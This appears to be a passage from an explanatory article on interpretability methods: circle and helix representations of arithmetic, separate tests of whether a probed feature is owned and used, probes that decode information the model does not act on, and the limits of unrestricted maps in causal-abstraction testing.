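½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

On a clock face, 8 + 6, 1 + 1 and 11 + 3 all give 2 o'clock, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 1 and 7. The network only has to recognise that line to get the answer. The sum 4 + 10 also gives 2 o'clock, but 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which also lies on the lines for all the other even answers. A network that uses this method needs other circles to find the answer in such cases.

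Patching a donor's point into the circle should change the answer in the same way under either algorithm, so a successful patch shows that the network uses the circle but not how it uses it. A better test keeps the sum a + b fixed and varies the difference between the inputs. The Clock's scores depend only on the sum, while the Pizza's signal weakens as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle.

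Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched abruptly between the algorithms as network width and attention strength changed. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both types of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, the rule for determining a number from its remainders for several periods. This is compatible with the earlier result because two networks can combine their circles in the same way and still differ in how they add on each one.

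### Does the shape belong to the concept?

A network may use a circle that an investigator has credited to the wrong property. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. A probe trained on the last digit could succeed by reading the 21, and any shape it found could belong to that product. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, therefore separate four claims:

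- **Decodable:** a probe can read the concept from the activations.
- **Shaped:** the activations form a particular shape as the concept varies.
- **Owned:** the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one.
- **Used:** the model's output depends on the shape.

They tested all four on two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. They read activations only at the equals sign and only for problems the model answered correctly. The 108 concepts included digits, carries, partial products and properties such as odd or even. They examined five layers of each model and prepared the activations in three ways: unchanged, rescaled to length 1, or with the direction that raises the correct answer's score removed. There are 4,860 combinations of model, layer, concept and preparation, each called a *cell*.

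To test whether each concept was decodable, the researchers averaged the activations for each of its values and kept the directions in which these averages varied more than in 99% of random reshufflings. Without preprocessing, at least one direction passed in 89% of the cells (1,445 of 1,620), and the median number of directions was nine. But 78% to 91% of concept pairs had directions closer together than expected by chance, so decodable concepts often share directions.

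**Shape.** They then compared six named shapes within those directions. If z holds the activation's coordinates there and φ(v) lists a shape's features for the value v, the model is

z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise

A circle has the features cos ωv and sin ωv. A helix adds v, and a *ribbon*, which is a helix whose radius changes with v, also adds v cos ωv and v sin ωv. A torus combines two circles with different periods. The baseline is a cubic polynomial. For each shape, the Bayesian comparison computes the *evidence*

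Z = ∫ p(z | W) p(W) dW

Z is the probability of the data averaged over all possible weights W, with more plausible weights counting for more. A flexible shape can match more patterns, but most of its weights match the data badly and lower the average. The researchers accepted a shape if its log Z was at least 5 above the baseline's, meaning the data were at least about 150 times as probable under that shape as under the baseline. For concepts with six or fewer values, they required a difference of at least 10.

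The ribbon had the highest evidence in 1,208 of 1,457 cells and the torus in 230, and one or the other won each of the 338 clearest comparisons. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the number helix. The result is weak evidence for a ribbon in particular, because the ribbon and the torus have more features than any other candidate, and the ribbon includes the circle and the helix as special cases. The penalty for extra features grows only slowly with the number of problems, while the reward for fitting a slight irregularity grows in proportion to it. With thousands of problems in many cells, a small departure from a helix is enough for the ribbon to win. The helix with four periods was not among the candidates.

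For 46 of the concepts, the researchers had listed the related concepts before running any experiment. They removed from the activations every direction they had found for those related concepts, then fitted the shape again. They counted a shape as owned by its concept only if its lead over the baseline grew. Shapes were owned in 253 of 1,330 cells (19%), and the researchers called the other 81% inherited. None of the 217 shapes for the answer's digits and the carries counted as owned.

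One of the owned shapes belongs to the sum of the two tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J. Removing the directions for both digits took away 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's lead in log Z rose from 29,580 to 55,758. However, a shape still counts as inherited if its lead shrinks but remains large, so the 81% does not mean that four fifths of the shapes disappeared.

Ablating all the directions found for a concept lowered the model's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the directions that the concept's shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J. The researchers counted a shape as used if ablating it changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than ablating random directions did. By this measure, the models used 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited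 ones, so owned shapes were no more likely to affect the output.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed every test. About a third passed the strictest test of shape, a fifth passed the test of ownership and two fifths passed the test of use. If these results were unrelated, about 33 cells would have passed all three. The total is low mainly because each cell had to pass several tests, so it does not mean that probes are wrong 97% of the time. Several of the 46 are the same case under different preparations, so there are only 26 distinct combinations of model, task, layer and concept.

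Kumar and colleagues call the count conservative and acknowledge several limits:

- Removing related concepts may delete directions that belong to the concept itself, which makes an owned shape look inherited. A related concept missing from the list has the opposite effect.
- The method can only choose among shapes that the investigator has named.
- The results apply to one prompt format, one token position, answers of a single token and models of 6 to 9 billion parameters.
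- Random directions do not control for routes that are dormant on ordinary inputs, like coordinate v in the earlier example, or for how unnatural the changed activations are.
- To show that the model needs a shape, one would have to remove every other trace of the concept at the same time.

They also did not move activations along the fitted shapes, so their results show that the output depends on the shapes' directions but do not show that it follows the curves.

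### Readable information that does not drive the output

Even when an MLP probe far outscores a linear one, the network may not use the information the probe decodes. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a transformer of 25.7 million parameters trained to predict the effect of changing one variable on another. Its prompts describe invented worlds, in some of which a hidden common cause gives the correlation between the two variables the opposite sign from the true effect. On new worlds with such a common cause, the model's answers followed the correlation.

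An MLP probe could tell families of worlds apart with an AUC of 0.962, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for a linear probe, but the model's answers did not reflect the differences between worlds that mattered. On kinds of worlds left out of its training, the MLP probe's AUC was only 0.366 to 0.658, so it had probably learned features of the familiar families rather than a general code. Its target was also the type of world rather than the answer the model had to give.

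The model could still respond to the right activations. When Xun replaced the activations at the tokens describing the evidence with those from a counterpart run, the model's answers shifted by 89% of the desired amount on average. Adding a single vector to the activations worked much less well, reducing the model's constant pull towards the misleading answer from 0.382 to 0.264, while the goal was 0.08. Xun tried only vectors that were differences between average activations, at two strengths, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no linear direction at this place in the network would be enough.

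Linear probes can also detect information that has little effect on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features and ablated some of them while the model was instructed to lie. Ablating 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. The contrast is therefore real but smaller than in the paper's headline comparison, which compares the 6% with up to 27% for larger sets of features that mattered to both the probe and the output.

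In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) asked eight language models how two shapes in a technical drawing were related, for example whether they were parallel. Linear probes scored at least 0.683 and the models' own answers at most 0.344, where chance is 0.125. Part of this gap may come from how the question was asked, because fine-tuning three of the models on only 400 examples improved their answers substantially.

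### The objection to unrestricted maps

Some transformed codes need a nonlinear intervention. Rotating the coordinates is enough to isolate the plane of a circle. In BlueDot's puzzle network, however, a single position t encoded food by its sign and country by its distance from zero, so patching t replaces both properties. To change only the country, an investigator can split t into its sign and its distance from zero, replace the distance with the donor's, and recombine them. If t is 3 (food, no country) and the donor's t is −1 (a country, no food), the result is 1, which encodes food and a country.

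This map is simple and easy to justify, but an investigator could choose a far more complicated one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes uninformative if there is no limit on the map. In *causal abstraction*, the framework they use, the investigator writes a hypothesis as an algorithm with intermediate variables. An invertible map φ converts the activation into a new list of numbers, and each variable is assigned its own part of that list. To intervene, the investigator computes φ(h), replaces one variable's part with the donor's, and applies φ⁻¹. The hypothesis passes if the network then produces the output that the algorithm predicts.

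The theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a perfect map exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Since every activation identifies its input, φ can look up the input, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and write it into the chosen part of the list. When the investigator swaps in a donor's value, the new list usually matches no real input, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation, including one that the later layers turn into the predicted output. If the list does match a real input, the network already gives the right answer.

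The premises are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding. The premise about outputs can fail when some tokens can never get the highest score, but Grivas and colleagues found that this is rare in practice.

Experiments show that such maps can also be learned. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesis was that the network first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, the hypothesis passed almost every test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even when that model had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem does not cover the random-weight result because it assumes a network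 that solves the task.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. With these, the hypothesis came close to passing every test only on the fully trained model, and its score during training roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesized variable, and that more flexible maps increase this risk. In one such case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

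A linear restriction also excludes maps like the one from t to its sign and size. How much this matters in practice is unclear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role had a nonlinear code. (It counts circles as linear features with several dimensions.) But most searches use linear tools.

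Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, because the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names that were not in the training data, its accuracy was low. It did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed the problem. As with probes, the investigator has to hold out whole values and repeat the test on an untrained network. A simple map is also less likely to overfit in this way. Splitting t into sign and size requires no training once the investigator has found the axis and its centre, whereas an eight-layer map has many weights that can learn the task.
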